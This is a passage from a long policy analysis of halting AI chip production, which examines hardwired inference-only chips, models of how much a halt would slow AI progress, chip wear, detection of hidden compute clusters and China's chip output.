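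This is a strong argument against unlimited production, but Scher and colleagues allow for a cap that covers replacements and modest growth. Such a cap would prevent most of the problem, so the choice between a cap and a halt depends mainly on how many of the permitted chips would escape supervision.

### The "hardwired" pause

Krueger has since proposed a "hardwired" pause, described in *The midterms weren't really about data centers* (Krueger, 2026) and in a longer paper written with a team of 26 researchers. Factories would stop making chips that can train AI and instead make inference-only chips, each of which could run only approved models. Governments would also replace existing AI chips with the new kind.

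Krueger's April proposal would have taken away most of the hardware that AI services run on. The hardwired pause would let people keep using AI, which would reduce the economic damage. Many buyers might also want the new chips. Positron AI, which sells inference servers, says inference makes up two thirds of all AI workloads (Knight, 2026, *Inference drives two-thirds of AI workloads, changing chip deployment*).

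The other advantage is that a stolen or smuggled inference-only chip would be useless for training a better model. Krueger therefore thinks the plan could work without trust in China. To cheat, a country would have to hide many old chips or make new ones in secret. Krueger expects governments could locate more than 99.9% of existing chips.

The plan would also make violations easier to recognize. If people used inference-only chips for everyday work, they would have few innocent reasons to keep training chips, and an undeclared stock of them would be as suspicious as a stock of highly enriched uranium.

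### A model built into silicon

A startup called Taalas has already made a chip that can run only one model. Its HC1 contains Llama 3.1 8B, a small model with 8 billion weights that Meta released in 2024. A GPU keeps a model's weights in separate memory and reads them for each token, or word fragment, that it produces. This lets a GPU run any model, but moving the weights takes time and energy. The HC1 stores the weights permanently in its circuits, so its owner cannot load a different model.

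The chip produces up to 17,000 tokens per second, according to a company figure cited in *Hardwired Distributed Processing Units for Inference* (2026). Taalas says it can turn a new model into a chip in about two months because it changes only part of the wiring. Turing Post reports that the company raised $169 million early in 2026, and AMD bought it in August. The purchase suggests that hardwired chips could succeed commercially even without a pause.

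The HC1 is still a long way from replacing a modern data center. DeepSeek-R1, with 671 billion weights, would need about 84 chips at the same density. *Physical Foundation Models* (2026) adds that hardwiring removes only some of the demands of inference, because a language model also has to store intermediate results for the text it has processed so far. These results change constantly, so they need ordinary rewritable memory, and more of it when the model works on long documents.

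Larger models would also require more masks. *Hardwired-Neurons Language Processing Units as General-Purpose Cognitive Substrates* (2025) considers how to build an OpenAI model with 120 billion weights into a set of chips. If every chip needed its own complete set of masks, the masks would cost at least $6 billion. The paper proposes storing the weights in the pattern of the metal wires. The chips can then share 60 of their 70 mask layers, and the cost falls to around $54 million. That is affordable for a widely used model but probably not for a small company with a specialized one.

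Taalas built the HC1 without HBM or advanced packaging. If other hardwired chips can also do without them, governments could shut down all HBM production and advanced packaging and still allow inference-only chips. Inspectors would have a simple rule to enforce at those plants, but they would still need to check masks at the fabs. The fabs would keep their staff and machines, so if a government abandoned the pause, they could start making training chips again immediately and deliver the first ones in about seven months, provided that the packaging and memory plants reopened in time.

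### Could inference-only chips help to train AI?

Training and inference both start with the model making a prediction. In training, the computer then compares the prediction with the right answer, works backward through the network to find how each weight contributed to the error, and adjusts the weights. *Hardware Acceleration for Neural Networks* (2025) explains that a training chip needs circuits for these extra operations, more memory and greater numerical precision. According to Stratechery's *The Inference Shift*, a large training run also needs fast links between chips, because every chip has to share its results with the others before the next step. An inference chip may lack all of this, but weights fixed in the wiring are the strongest barrier to training, because training changes the weights and nobody can rewire billions of connections inside a finished chip.

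Other ways to restrict a chip to inference would be available sooner but would be easier to defeat.

- Slow network cables make large training runs impractical, as If Anyone Builds It's *Article VII* suggests. The owner could replace the cables, and better training methods might need less communication.
- *Can Hardware Save Us from Software?* describes security features in the chip that could allow only inference. An owner who broke the security would have an ordinary AI chip.
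- A secure enclave, a protected part of a processor, can produce a signed record of the code it runs. *Beyond Training* (2026) estimates that companies could adapt existing systems to do this for inference within two or three years. Someone would still have to check the records.
- A chip can have a fixed architecture but rewritable weights, like the design in *Exstill* (2026). The owner could easily load an improved model, including an unapproved one.

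Although the HC1 is hardwired, it accepts adapters, which are small sets of extra weights that modify the model's behavior. A user could train an adapter on another computer to remove the model's safety training, then load it onto the chip. A user might even be able to train one on the chip itself, because researchers showed in 2023 how to fine-tune language models by making small random changes and measuring the results, without working backward through the network. An adapter could not turn Llama 3.1 8B into a leading model, but an inference-only chip meant to enforce a pause should probably not accept adapters from its owner.

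Inference-only chips could also generate data for training models on other hardware. At full speed, 28 HC1s would generate about 15 trillion tokens in a year, roughly as much text as Meta used to train Llama 3.1. Text from a small model would not be very useful for training a much better one. A stronger hardwired model could be more useful, because it could attempt millions of mathematics or programming problems, and a cheater could then train a new model on the correct solutions using hidden GPUs.

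This method would become less effective after the first round. In today's reinforcement learning, developers repeatedly update the model and let the improved version make new attempts. A hardwired chip would keep producing attempts from the old version, so later rounds would depend more on the hidden GPUs.

A more serious gap in the plan is that hardwired models could still be used for AI research. *AI Breakout Time* argues that existing models already help researchers develop their successors considerably faster. A hardwired model that is good at programming could look for more efficient training methods, and each one it found would reduce the number of hidden chips a cheater needed. People can also get more out of a fixed model by giving it more time or better tools, or by having many copies work together. *The Closing Window* rates new paradigms and inference scaling, the use of more compute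 to run a model, as almost impossible to reverse.

Governments could also supervise inference. AI Frontiers' *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* suggests auditing the largest computing jobs for AI research and limiting how long AI agents may work without human involvement. Inspectors could enforce these measures in big data centers, but not on a smuggled chip, which could still run models that do AI research. Krueger's claim that a stolen chip cannot advance AI is therefore too strong, although it is true of training. Approving only models that are poor at AI research would help, but the skills needed for that research also make a model useful to ordinary programmers.

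### Approving models and correcting their faults

Someone would have to decide which models to put into silicon. An international council modeled on the MIRI agreement would give the United States and China each a veto, which either could use to block the other's models. National regulators could decide faster, but then every country would have to trust the others not to approve a model that speeds up AI research. The regulators would also determine which companies had products to sell, and some governments would surely favor models that repeated their own political views.

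Once a regulator had approved a model, inspectors could check that the factory built that model into its chips. They could compare the approved weights with the mask designs and then give sample chips test questions. Because the weights never change, a chip should give the same answers as the approved model with the same settings.

The approval might turn out to be a mistake. Developers usually respond to a fault by updating the model or withdrawing it, as Anthropic did in June 2026. *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (2025) notes that once dangerous models exist, governments have to concentrate on inference, because limits on training come too late. Hardwired chips would make inference harder to restrict if their models proved dangerous. Neither the developer nor the regulator could correct the weights, and a way around the model's safeguards might work for as long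 as the chip did.

Regulators could require software that filters the model's answers, but a thief could run the chip without it. They could allow corrective adapters that carry the regulator's digital signature. These could repair faults, but anyone who stole the signing key or broke the chip's security could also modify the model. A remote off switch would be more decisive but would raise the same fears of foreign control as it does in other chips. The last resort would be a recall. It would take longer than the two months Taalas needs for a new design, since factories would then have to produce the replacements and owners would have to return the old chips.

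Regulators could reduce the risk by approving only models that many people had already used for a year or so on ordinary, monitored chips. Users would have found many of the faults by then. The hardwired models would always be somewhat out of date, which matters less during a pause because the best permitted models would hardly improve.

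## How much a halt would slow AI

How much a production halt would slow AI depends on how much of AI's progress comes from new chips rather than better methods.

### A simple model

AI developers build stronger models with more training compute, which comes from more and better chips, and with better methods. Methods such as new network designs, cleaner data and improved training techniques let developers get more out of the same compute. A halt in chip production would end the growth in training compute but leave people free to improve methods.

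Suppose the training compute of leading models grows by a factor h each year, and better methods make each unit of compute a times as useful. "Effective compute", the product of the two, then grows by h × a. Models' test scores have risen by roughly the same amount with each doubling of compute, so yearly progress is proportional to the natural logarithm (ln) of this growth, which is ln h + ln a. A halt removes ln h:

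pace under a halt = ln a ÷ (ln h + ln a)

If h is 4 and a is 6, the pace is 1.79 ÷ 3.18, or about 56% of normal. An advance that would have taken ten years would take almost 18.

A freeze only on faster chips would slow AI much less than a full halt. According to the analysis that Grunewald and Phenicie cite, better chips account for 27% of the growth in training compute. Without that contribution, AI would still progress at about 88% of its current pace.

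Recent data support a value of about 4 for h. *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* finds that OpenAI's spending on compute is growing threefold a year and Anthropic's fourfold, to nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026. A dollar also buys more compute each year. But the world's stock of AI chips grows only about 2.6-fold a year. A developer can outpace that growth for a while by taking a larger share of the chips, but not for a decade, so 2.6 may be the better figure for a long halt. With that figure, AI would advance during a halt at 65% of its pace without one, because the halt would remove less growth in compute.

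### How fast methods improve

The value of *a* is much less certain. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) combines the results of 179 models on 38 tests into one scale of capability. To estimate how much compute helps by itself, the paper uses three families of Meta's Llama models, because models in the same family share their methods but differ in size. It attributes the remaining progress to methods, and estimates that the compute needed for a given score falls about sixfold a year.

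Their results offer a partial check on the formula. The best models gained 0.55 points a year on this scale, and would have gained about 0.3 with training compute held fixed. That is 55% of the actual pace, almost the same as the formula's 56%. However, both percentages rely on the same uncertain estimate of how much compute helps. One Llama family implies that methods improve fourfold a year, another twentyfold. The full range runs from no improvement, in which case a halt would stop progress, to 50-fold.

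*Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) uses the length of the software tasks that AI can complete to estimate that algorithmic efficiency grows about 3.5-fold a year. An older study of pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to predict text, found growth of about threefold a year between 2012 and 2023.

The highest estimates measure how quickly other developers catch up with the leaders. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) calculates that the compute needed to match an existing level of ability falls 16- to 60-fold a year. Critics say this result depends on a few models, such as Grok 3, whose developers used far more compute than they needed. Latecomers can also copy the leaders' methods. The high figures are therefore a better guide to how soon small developers could reproduce today's models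 than to progress at the frontier.

| Yearly gain from methods | Basis | Pace under a halt if h = 4 | Pace under a halt if h = 2.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3-fold | Pretraining, 2012–2023 | 44% (2.3 times as long) | 53% (1.9 times) |
| 3.5-fold | Length of software tasks | 47% (2.1 times) | 57% (1.8 times) |
| 6-fold | Many tests combined | 56% (1.8 times) | 65% (1.5 times) |
| 16-fold | Catching up, low estimate | 67% (1.5 times) | 74% (1.3 times) |
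| 60-fold | Catching up, high estimate | 75% (1.3 times) | 81% (1.2 times) |

One participant in an online discussion guessed that a worldwide end to processor production would make AI progress take 1.3 to 3 times as long. The table covers most of that range. A factor of 3 is plausible only if a halt also slows the discovery of better methods, an effect the formula leaves out.

### Progress at Anthropic and OpenAI

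*Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) provides some of the strongest evidence that methods matter. Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, writes that recent gains in capability have come mainly from better algorithms. Anthropic trained most of this year's Claude models, including some that advanced the frontier, with less than 10^26 FLOP, while Grok 4 took about 5 × 10^26 FLOP in 2025.

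OpenAI's models predicted text about equally well from GPT-4 in 2023 to GPT-5.2 almost three years later, according to *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026). Nearly all the progress in that period came from post-training, which teaches a text predictor to solve problems and follow instructions, and from reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer. Epoch AI's index of capabilities has risen by 14 points a year since the first reasoning models appeared in September 2024, compared with 6 points a year for models without reasoning. Mowshowitz writes that pretraining has started to improve again since GPT-5.3.

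These findings are a reason to choose a higher value for a, but chips still matter. Reasoning models use more compute for each answer, and a final training run uses only a small part of a developer's compute. A run of 10^26 FLOP would take about 70 million hours on an H100 working at 40% of its rated speed. At $2 an hour, it would cost $140 million, or 1.4% of what Anthropic spends on compute in a quarter. Much of the rest goes to serving customers and running the experiments that lead to better methods. Kaplan still considers compute possibly the most important resource in AI research.

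Ivanov's *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%* holds one source of progress fixed by comparing open models that predict text equally well. Newer models still improved at 52% of the usual pace, with a likely range of 35 to 75%. This is close to the formula's result, but a halt would differ from Ivanov's comparison in two ways. The developers of these models could use more compute for post-training, which a halt would restrict. But under a halt, developers could still improve pretraining through better methods, which the comparison excludes.

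### Research needs chips too

Researchers find better methods largely by experiment. They train many small models, changing one feature at a time, then try the most promising changes on larger models. If they cannot get more chips for this work, they may find improvements more slowly.

Whitfill and colleagues build a forecast on this idea using the "time horizon", a measure from METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems. An AI system's time horizon is the number of hours a skilled person would need for software tasks that the system completes half the time. The time horizon doubled about every seven months from 2019 to 2025. In their model, how fast methods improve depends on the compute available for experiments, and each improvement may be harder to find than the last. If compute grows half as fast in the model, the time horizon also grows half as fast.

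One part of the model was tested on the Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5 families. Time horizons rose with training compute at a similar rate in both, as the model requires, although two families are not much evidence. Under OpenAI's own spending plans, compute would grow more slowly from about 2028. According to the model, this slowdown would mean that AI reached a time horizon of one month in 2033 instead of 2029. If the AI had to succeed 80% of the time, the delay would be seven years.

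A halt would be much harsher than this slowdown. Under the same equations, methods would still improve with no growth in compute, but more and more slowly. A rough calculation with their figures suggests that ten years under a halt would bring only about as much progress as one to one and a half years bring now.

The basic model is probably too pessimistic about research, because it treats chips as the only limit on it. When Whitfill and colleagues also account for staff numbers, halving compute growth cuts progress by 45% instead of 50%. By the same arithmetic, ending compute growth would eventually cut progress by about 90%. Even that figure assumes that staff numbers keep growing 1.6-fold a year, as OpenAI's have.

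Others in the online discussion expected a smaller effect. One supposed that about half of progress in methods depends on growing hardware. A halt would then remove the half of overall progress that comes directly from chips and half of the rest, leaving about a quarter. A run of the AI Futures Model, a forecasting model, produced a similar result. If compute stopped growing at the start of 2027, AI that can automate programming would arrive in 2039 instead of 2030. If compute stopped growing two years later, the delay would be only about a year, because most of the necessary research would already be done.

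Some methods also work well only at large scale. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) examined an estimate that better methods made training language models 22,000 times as efficient between 2012 and 2023. They removed known improvements from small models to measure how much each had helped. Even after adding published results for other methods, they could explain less than a hundredfold gain at small scale.

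Gundlach and colleagues argue that the most important methods help large models more. The transformer, the network design behind nearly all current language models, needed about an eighth of the compute of its predecessor to reach one level of performance, and a twenty-ninth to reach a higher one. They conclude that limits on compute might considerably slow progress in methods, because developers need large training runs both to discover such methods and to benefit from them. But their largest models had only 29 million weights, and they did not study reinforcement learning, which has become much more important since 2023.

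*How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?* (Josephson, 2025) reports that three methods that work at any scale gave a small model the equivalent of 3.5 times as much compute, while methods that need scale have given 10 to 50 times as much. DeepSeek trained its V3 model in 2.8 million GPU-hours, compared with 30.8 million for Meta's largest Llama 3.1 model, mainly by using methods that work best at scale. Josephson expects hardware controls to slow AI but not stop it.

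The example also shows that "scale" can be fairly modest: DeepSeek used about 2,000 chips, and a halt would leave many companies with at least that many. Davidson adds that AI companies probably measure their progress every few months (*Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, 2026). Training compute grows little in that time, so little of the progress they credit to better methods would come from larger training runs.

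A halt would keep experiments at their present size rather than shrink them. The most likely result is therefore between those of the simple formula and the model by Whitfill and colleagues, and a given advance would take perhaps two to four times as long. This estimate excludes any further increase in the research that AI systems do themselves.

### What developers could do with existing chips

A halt would not limit the size of training runs at first. A developer using 5% of the 50 million H100-equivalents for four months, at 40% of their rated speed, could train a model with about 10^28 FLOP. That is about 20 times the compute used to train Grok 4, and at least 100 times that used for most of this year's Claude models. If training runs grew fourfold a year, they would take more than two years to reach that size from Grok 4's.

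Developers could also move chips from serving customers to research. A company that uses two thirds of its compute for inference could triple its compute for research and training by switching all of its inference chips. That increase would equal about ten months of growth at the fourfold rate. But the company could do this only once, and it would lose its income from customers.

However, commercial pressure might well lead companies to move chips from research to inference. Customers would pay more to use models as the models improved and chips became scarce. A government that cared more about powerful AI than about revenue could resist this pressure, as could a developer with very patient investors.

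Outsiders know little about how companies divide their compute. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes regular figures on this and on how much research is done by AI. If every large developer had to give governments such figures, governments could see whether developers were moving chips into research during a halt.

### How fast chips wear out

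Existing chips would gradually fail, and nobody could replace them. If 9% failed each year, 39% would be left after ten years. When Meta trained Llama 3.1 on 16,384 H100s in 2024, faults in the chips or their memory interrupted the work about 220 times in 54 days. That would amount to 9% of the chips a year if every fault had destroyed a chip.

Most faults are less serious than that. *The Ghost in the Datacenter* (2026) cites an average of at most 56.6 hours between failures for a cluster of 3,000 GPUs, or about 155 failures a year. That is equivalent to 5% of the chips, but technicians can often fix the problem with a restart or a repair. *Characterizing GPU Resilience and Impact on AI/HPC Systems* (2025), which covers two and a half years of errors on the American supercomputer Delta, projects that larger systems would need 5 to 20% spare capacity to cope with failures. This figure also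 measures interruptions rather than permanent losses.

At the supercomputing center that Avellar and Grunewald cite, operators replaced about 0.45% of their chips a year. At that rate, 96% of chips would still be working after a decade without replacements. Older chips may fail more often, and few AI chips have spent ten years in heavy use, so the real share could be considerably lower. But owners could make chips last longer by running them less hard and taking parts from broken machines.

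Chips wearing out would do little to slow AI. Even if 9% of the stock wore out each year, it would shrink by a factor of 2.6 over ten years, and if AI methods improved sixfold a year, they would make up for that loss in about six months. Wear would matter more if a halt severely slowed research.

### AI systems that do AI research

AI systems already do part of the research that improves their successors. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) is the most detailed outside study of this effect, although Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) concludes from METR's study that Anthropic has probably crossed its own threshold for "dramatic acceleration". That threshold is met when capabilities advance at twice the fastest sustained pace seen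 before AI contributed much to research, and AI is a plausible cause.

Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, disputes how much of this is due to AI. METR attributes 80% of the acceleration to it. Tadepalli argues that Anthropic had good reason to give its faster researchers more compute as well, and that AI's share falls below half after allowing for this. The argument uses a simple formula, in which labor includes work by both people and AI:

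speed of progress in methods ∝ labor^0.55 × research compute^0.45

Under this formula, a halt looks much less effective. Suppose research compute stays fixed but AI triples research labor. Methods would then improve 1.8 times as fast as now. With h at 4 and a at 6, that is enough to keep AI advancing at today's pace despite the loss of chip growth. If AI increased research labor tenfold, progress would be about twice as fast as today, even with no new chips.

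The real effect would probably be smaller, because AI systems doing research need chips that could otherwise be used for experiments, and because improvements may become harder to find. A halt would still make a large difference, since without one the same AI systems would get more compute every year. In Tadepalli's formula, four times as much research compute makes progress 1.9 times as fast. A halt could therefore prevent a great deal of acceleration and still not give safety researchers the extra years they want.

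### Why advocates want limits on research

*The Closing Window* cites estimates that the compute needed to reach a given capability falls by a factor of 3 to 60 each year. It argues that governments would need to restrict some AI research to restrain AI for more than a few months. Without such limits, dangerous models would require fewer and fewer chips, until clusters too small for inspectors to find would be enough.

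The draft agreement by Scher and colleagues would leave clusters of up to 16 H100s unmonitored. Running at 40% of its rated speed, a cluster of that size would need about five years for a training run of 10^24 FLOP, or two years under the agreement's more optimistic assumptions. If a dangerous model takes 10^26 FLOP to train today, better training methods would reduce that to 10^24 in about 4.2 years if they improved threefold a year, 2.6 years at sixfold, and 1.1 years at 60-fold. A ten-year halt would therefore lose much of its value well before it ended. These estimates could be too short, however, because many of the best methods help small training runs less than large ones.

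*backslashN's Shortform* (2026) calls Anthropic's figures really bad news for agreements that depend on monitoring compute. One such proposal, Plan A, would let developers share better methods publicly, on the assumption that governments could watch every cluster large enough to use them dangerously. If dangerous models need less compute than expected, sharing methods would help secret projects. In a reply, Vladimir Nesov points out that Anthropic's statement covers most of this year's Claude models, not necessarily the strongest. Nesov guesses that a model as good as Anthropic's Fable 5.0 would take about 10^26 FLOP even with the newest methods.

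Existing laws have the same problem with fixed thresholds. California's AI safety law, SB 53, applies to models trained with more than 10^26 operations, so it may miss some very capable models trained with fewer. Anthropic has proposed a threshold one tenth as high, according to the Taiwanese newspaper 自由時報 (*AI變強不必一味堆晶片！Anthropic揭Claude進步關鍵在演算法*, 2026). Lawmakers would have to lower it again as methods improved, and the law would gradually cover more universities and small companies.

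Governments could restrict research by tracking leading AI researchers and interviewing them regularly. *The Closing Window* considers this feasible for now because fairly few people can advance frontier AI, so a secret program would have trouble recruiting them unnoticed. But researchers could move to countries outside the agreement, and governments might refuse to open classified programs to inspectors. Interviews would also be much less useful once AI systems could do the research themselves.

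A limit on research compute might be easier to enforce. *How should we define "capabilities activities" for the purpose of pacing?* (Westover and Sheffield, 2026) proposes a cap on the compute that companies use to make AI more capable. Doubtful cases would count toward the cap, and work that needs little compute would be exempt. This would leave theorists alone but restrict the large experiments that lead to some of the most valuable methods. It would also restrict AI systems that do research, since they need chips too.

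Companies would have a strong incentive to describe capability research as safety work or product development, and Westover and Sheffield accept that no definition can separate these perfectly. Inspectors would also have to know how companies use their chips. Knaan Harpaz wants a production halt because inspectors may be unable to find that out. If Harpaz is right, policymakers cannot rely on limits on research compute to make a halt last.

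Limits on research also have drawbacks. More efficient training methods save energy and money for harmless AI too, and safety researchers use many of the same techniques as developers. A ban on publishing methods would restrict free speech, and the American government's failure to suppress RSA encryption in the 1970s suggests that such a ban might not work for long. Gundlach and colleagues' findings support a narrower rule. If many of the most important methods need large experiments, governments could restrict those experiments and leave most university research alone.

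## Hidden chips and countries that keep producing

A production halt would leave tens of millions of AI chips in use and bind only the countries that joined it. Someone could defeat it with existing chips that inspectors failed to find, or with new chips from a factory outside the agreement. Inspectors would probably find large collections of chips but miss small ones. The main concern outside the agreement is China, the only country likely to make AI chips in quantity without help from Taiwan or South Korea.

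### Tracing the chips that already exist

*How to Catch a GPU*, which Raymond Koopmanschap and Otto Barten of the Existential Risk Observatory published in July 2026, starts from the rule that inspectors must control every group of chips large enough to break an agreement. They would have to do three things:

- keep the owners of monitored chips from using them for forbidden work
- make sure that every new chip goes to a monitored site
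- find the existing chips that nobody has declared

Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that, as dangerous models need fewer chips, finding undeclared chips will be the first of these tasks to become impossible, because a small data center looks like any other building. Yet the eight proposals they review focus mostly on chips that inspectors already control. Watching those chips remains feasible, because inspectors can check each one separately and, as a last resort, cut the power to the whole building. Following new chips also remains feasible as long as only a few plants make them.

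Halting production would make the search for hidden chips easier in one respect. Nobody could divert new chips to a hidden stock, so inspectors would have to find each chip only once.

They would start with a fair amount of information. The paper uses Epoch AI's count of 20.2 million AI chips, of which 15.7 million (78%) have a known owner. Epoch AI attributes about 1.1 million of the others to China as a whole. The remaining 3.4 million belong to smaller companies or unidentified owners.

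Far fewer chips have a known location. Epoch AI had traced only 15% of them to particular sites, though it had looked only for large sites. By September, its database covered an estimated 44% of the world's AI compute. Koopmanschap and Barten expect that investigators could trace much of the rest, leaving roughly a million chips unaccounted for.

### How small a site inspectors can find

The table combines the paper's findings on visibility with how long each site would take to do a large training run if its chips ran at 40% of their rated speed.

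| Size of site (H100-equivalents) | Power (megawatts) | What a satellite can see | Time for 10^25 FLOP | Time for 10^26 FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 100 | A very large cooling plant | 3 days | 1 month |
| 10,000 | 10 | A cooling plant too big for the building | 1 month | 9 to 10 months |
| 1,000 | 1 | Cooling units like those of a hospital or hotel | 9 to 10 months | 8 years |
| 100 | 0.1 | Nothing distinctive; the site fits in a 12-meter container | 8 years | 79 years |

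Cooling equipment is the main clue to a data center in satellite images. In one test, a program that searches such images found every site above 10 megawatts in its sample and missed all four smaller ones. Electricity records are also less useful for finding smaller sites. The world has an estimated 335 to 1,325 data centers above 10 megawatts, few enough for inspectors to visit. It has 10,000 to 30,000 above 0.1 megawatts, and millions of ordinary businesses use about as much power as the smallest of these. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that outsiders can find most sites above about 10,000 H100-equivalents, but that their chances fall sharply below that size.

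The limit depends on power, so it varies with the type of chip. Ten megawatts could run racks of Nvidia B200s with the computing capacity of about 14,000 H100s. Huawei's chips need more power for the same work. At the efficiency of its data center in Horinger, Inner Mongolia, 10 megawatts would run the equivalent of only about 4,800 H100s. A secret cluster of Chinese chips would therefore be easier to spot than a cluster of smuggled Nvidia chips with the same computing capacity.

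Koopmanschap and Barten admit that the figure of 10,000 rests on a single analysis of public information. Intelligence agencies may find smaller sites. But the figure is based on the assumption that nobody is trying to hide. If a government concealed its chips, they could not rule out secret sites of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents, though they consider the upper end difficult. They also leave open how the United States and China would check each other's domestic enforcement.

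*Is a pause enforceable?* (2026), a short summary of the paper, concludes that a pause seems enforceable as long as the forbidden training needs more than about 10,000 H100-equivalents. By that test, governments have little time left to stop others from training models like today's. Anthropic trained most of this year's Claude models with less than 10^26 FLOP, which a site just small enough to escape detection could do in under ten months. The site's owner would also need Anthropic's methods, and Anthropic surely used far more compute for the experiments behind them.

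The proposed limits on training differ a thousandfold, and the stricter one would be harder to enforce. *A Narrow Path* and Aguirre would prohibit runs above 10^27 FLOP. A site with 10,000 H100s would take about eight years to complete a run that large, so inspectors could concentrate on much larger sites. Scher and colleagues would prohibit runs above 10^24 FLOP, which 1,000 H100s could complete in a month in a building that satellites would probably miss. Their limit covers more of the models that might be dangerous, but inspectors would have to find much smaller sites.

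### The claim that governments could find 99.9%

Krueger is much more optimistic. According to the analysis behind the "hardwired" pause, governments could locate and control more than 99.9% of existing chips. The lower figures in *How to Catch a GPU* measure how many chips can be traced from public information, which links 78% to an owner and 15% to a building. Krueger's figure is a prediction of what governments could achieve with powers that private researchers lack, such as demanding sales records, questioning distributors and searching buildings.

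The prediction is plausible for most chips. Five American companies hold about 71% of the world's AI compute, and none of them could easily hide a data center from its own government. The last few percent would be harder to find because they include smuggled chips and perhaps military ones, whose owners have the strongest reasons to avoid a search. Finding the first 95% would therefore be weak evidence that inspectors could find the last 1%.

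Even if governments found 99.9% of the 20.2 million chips, about 20,000 would remain hidden. If one owner held them all and they were as fast as H100s on average, they could complete a run of 10^26 FLOP in about five months. At the end of this year, 0.1% of the stock will equal about 50,000 H100s, enough to complete the same run in two months. The danger would be far smaller if a thousand owners each had 20 of the missing chips. Governments therefore need to know the size of the largest hidden cluster as well as the percentage of chips they have found.

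### Training spread over many sites

A developer might also divide a training run among several small sites. Large training runs normally need very fast links between chips, but newer methods let each group of chips share its results less often, so slower connections are enough. *The Closing Window* rates the spread of these methods as difficult to reverse. It adds that these methods would be more dangerous if governments had lost track of existing chips, because developers would have more unmonitored hardware to combine.

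Ten sites with 1,000 H100-equivalents each would together have as much computing power as the smallest detectable site, although they would lose some of it to slower communication. The draft treaty would count them as one cluster if they worked on the same task. That would make the arrangement illegal but wouldn't help inspectors find the sites.

More sites also mean more employees, landlords and suppliers who might report them. If each site had a 5% chance of exposure in a year, independently of the others, the chance that at least one was exposed would be 40% for ten sites and over 99% for a hundred. Distributed training therefore weakens detection by satellite much more than detection by informers. Informers offer less protection in a country where people who report the government go to prison.

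### China's factories

If Taiwan, South Korea and the United States stopped making AI chips, most of the remaining production would be in China, where Huawei is the leading designer and SMIC is the leading manufacturer. *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?* (Somala and Bye, 2026) estimates that Huawei will produce about 4% as much compute as Nvidia this year. The longer report behind it, from Epoch AI, expects Huawei to make 1.5 million AI chips, equivalent to 880,000 of Nvidia's H100s, and Nvidia to make about 5.9 million, equivalent to 23 million H100s. Huawei's most powerful chip, the Ascend 950, does arithmetic about half as fast as the H100, which Nvidia launched in 2022.

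Memory is currently the main limit on Huawei's chip production. Chinese companies stockpiled more than 10 million stacks of foreign high-bandwidth memory (HBM) before American controls took effect in December 2024, but Epoch AI expects this supply to run out in 2026. Only about 240,000 of this year's 1.5 million chips will use Chinese HBM. If Huawei relied on Chinese HBM alone, its compute output could stay around 1% of Nvidia's through 2028. The Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit* similarly concludes that even a hundredfold increase in production by 2027 would leave Huawei with less than half of Nvidia's output.

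Half of Huawei's chips this year avoid the shortage of high-bandwidth memory (HBM) by using slower, ordinary memory. A production halt that defined AI chips by their HBM would miss them. But their total processing performance (TPP) of about 8,000 is higher than that of current gaming cards, so a limit on arithmetic speed could be set to cover them and not the gaming cards.

SMIC has no EUV machines. It prints fine patterns by exposing each layer several times with older equipment, which takes longer and wastes more chips. Its best process in mass production fits 113 million transistors into a square millimeter, half as many as TSMC's 3-nanometer process. China is trying to build its own EUV machine. Press reports in December 2025 described a prototype in Shenzhen that could generate EUV light but had not yet printed a working chip. Epoch AI does not expect usable Chinese machines until after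 2030.

Chinese developers have had mixed results with these chips. DeepSeek tried to train a model on Huawei hardware and went back to Nvidia's after Huawei's own engineers failed to complete a training run. More recently, the delivery company Meituan said it had trained a model with a trillion weights on 50,000 Chinese chips. Tech Buzz China's *The DeepSeek Leak and China's AI Hardware Claims* examines whether that claim is technically plausible. If the claim is true, Chinese hardware is already good enough for serious training, and its main weakness is that there is too little of it.

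Huawei also cannot supply other countries that refuse to join a halt. It has postponed sales abroad, according to *Huawei shelves global AI chip rollout as China's own demand outstrips supply* (Shilov, 2026). For the next few years, a country other than China that stayed outside the agreement would have hardly anyone to buy AI chips from.

### China's largest data centers

In November, Epoch AI compared the largest American and Chinese data centers. In *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap*, Cottier and Bye (2026) estimate that Huawei's site in Horinger has the computing power of 81,000 H100s. It is one of the largest in China, though two others may match or slightly exceed it. The world's largest, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee, had about 14 times as much computing power. By November 27, Epoch AI's *Colossus 2* put that site at 1,475,000 H100-equivalents,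 about 18 times Horinger's total. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* projects that the Chinese site will reach 141,000 H100-equivalents in early 2028.

Cottier and Bye worked mainly from satellite images. They counted the cooling units on each roof to estimate how much power the buildings could use, and looked for vapor and moving fans to see which units were operating. They then assumed that Huawei had filled the buildings with the chips it was selling at the time. The site was easy to find this way, but their 90% range runs from 36,000 to 141,000 H100-equivalents. That is too wide to show whether Huawei had moved 10,000 chips from Horinger to a secret location, which only inspectors inside the building could determine.

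### How long a Western halt would take to give China the lead

Suppose that every country except China stops making AI chips at the end of 2026, when the world's stock will equal about 50 million H100s. If each country's share of that stock matches its share of sales since 2022, the United States will have about 36 million and China 5 million. Suppose also that Chinese factories add half a million in 2027 and a million in 2028, in line with Epoch AI's estimate of how many China's memory supply can support. When China would overtake the United States then depends on how fast its output grows after that.

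| Chinese output after 2028 (H100-equivalents) | China's stock at the end of 2030 | Year China passes the United States |
|---|---|---|
| 1 million a year | 8.5 million | 2058 |
| Doubles every year | 12.5 million | 2032 |
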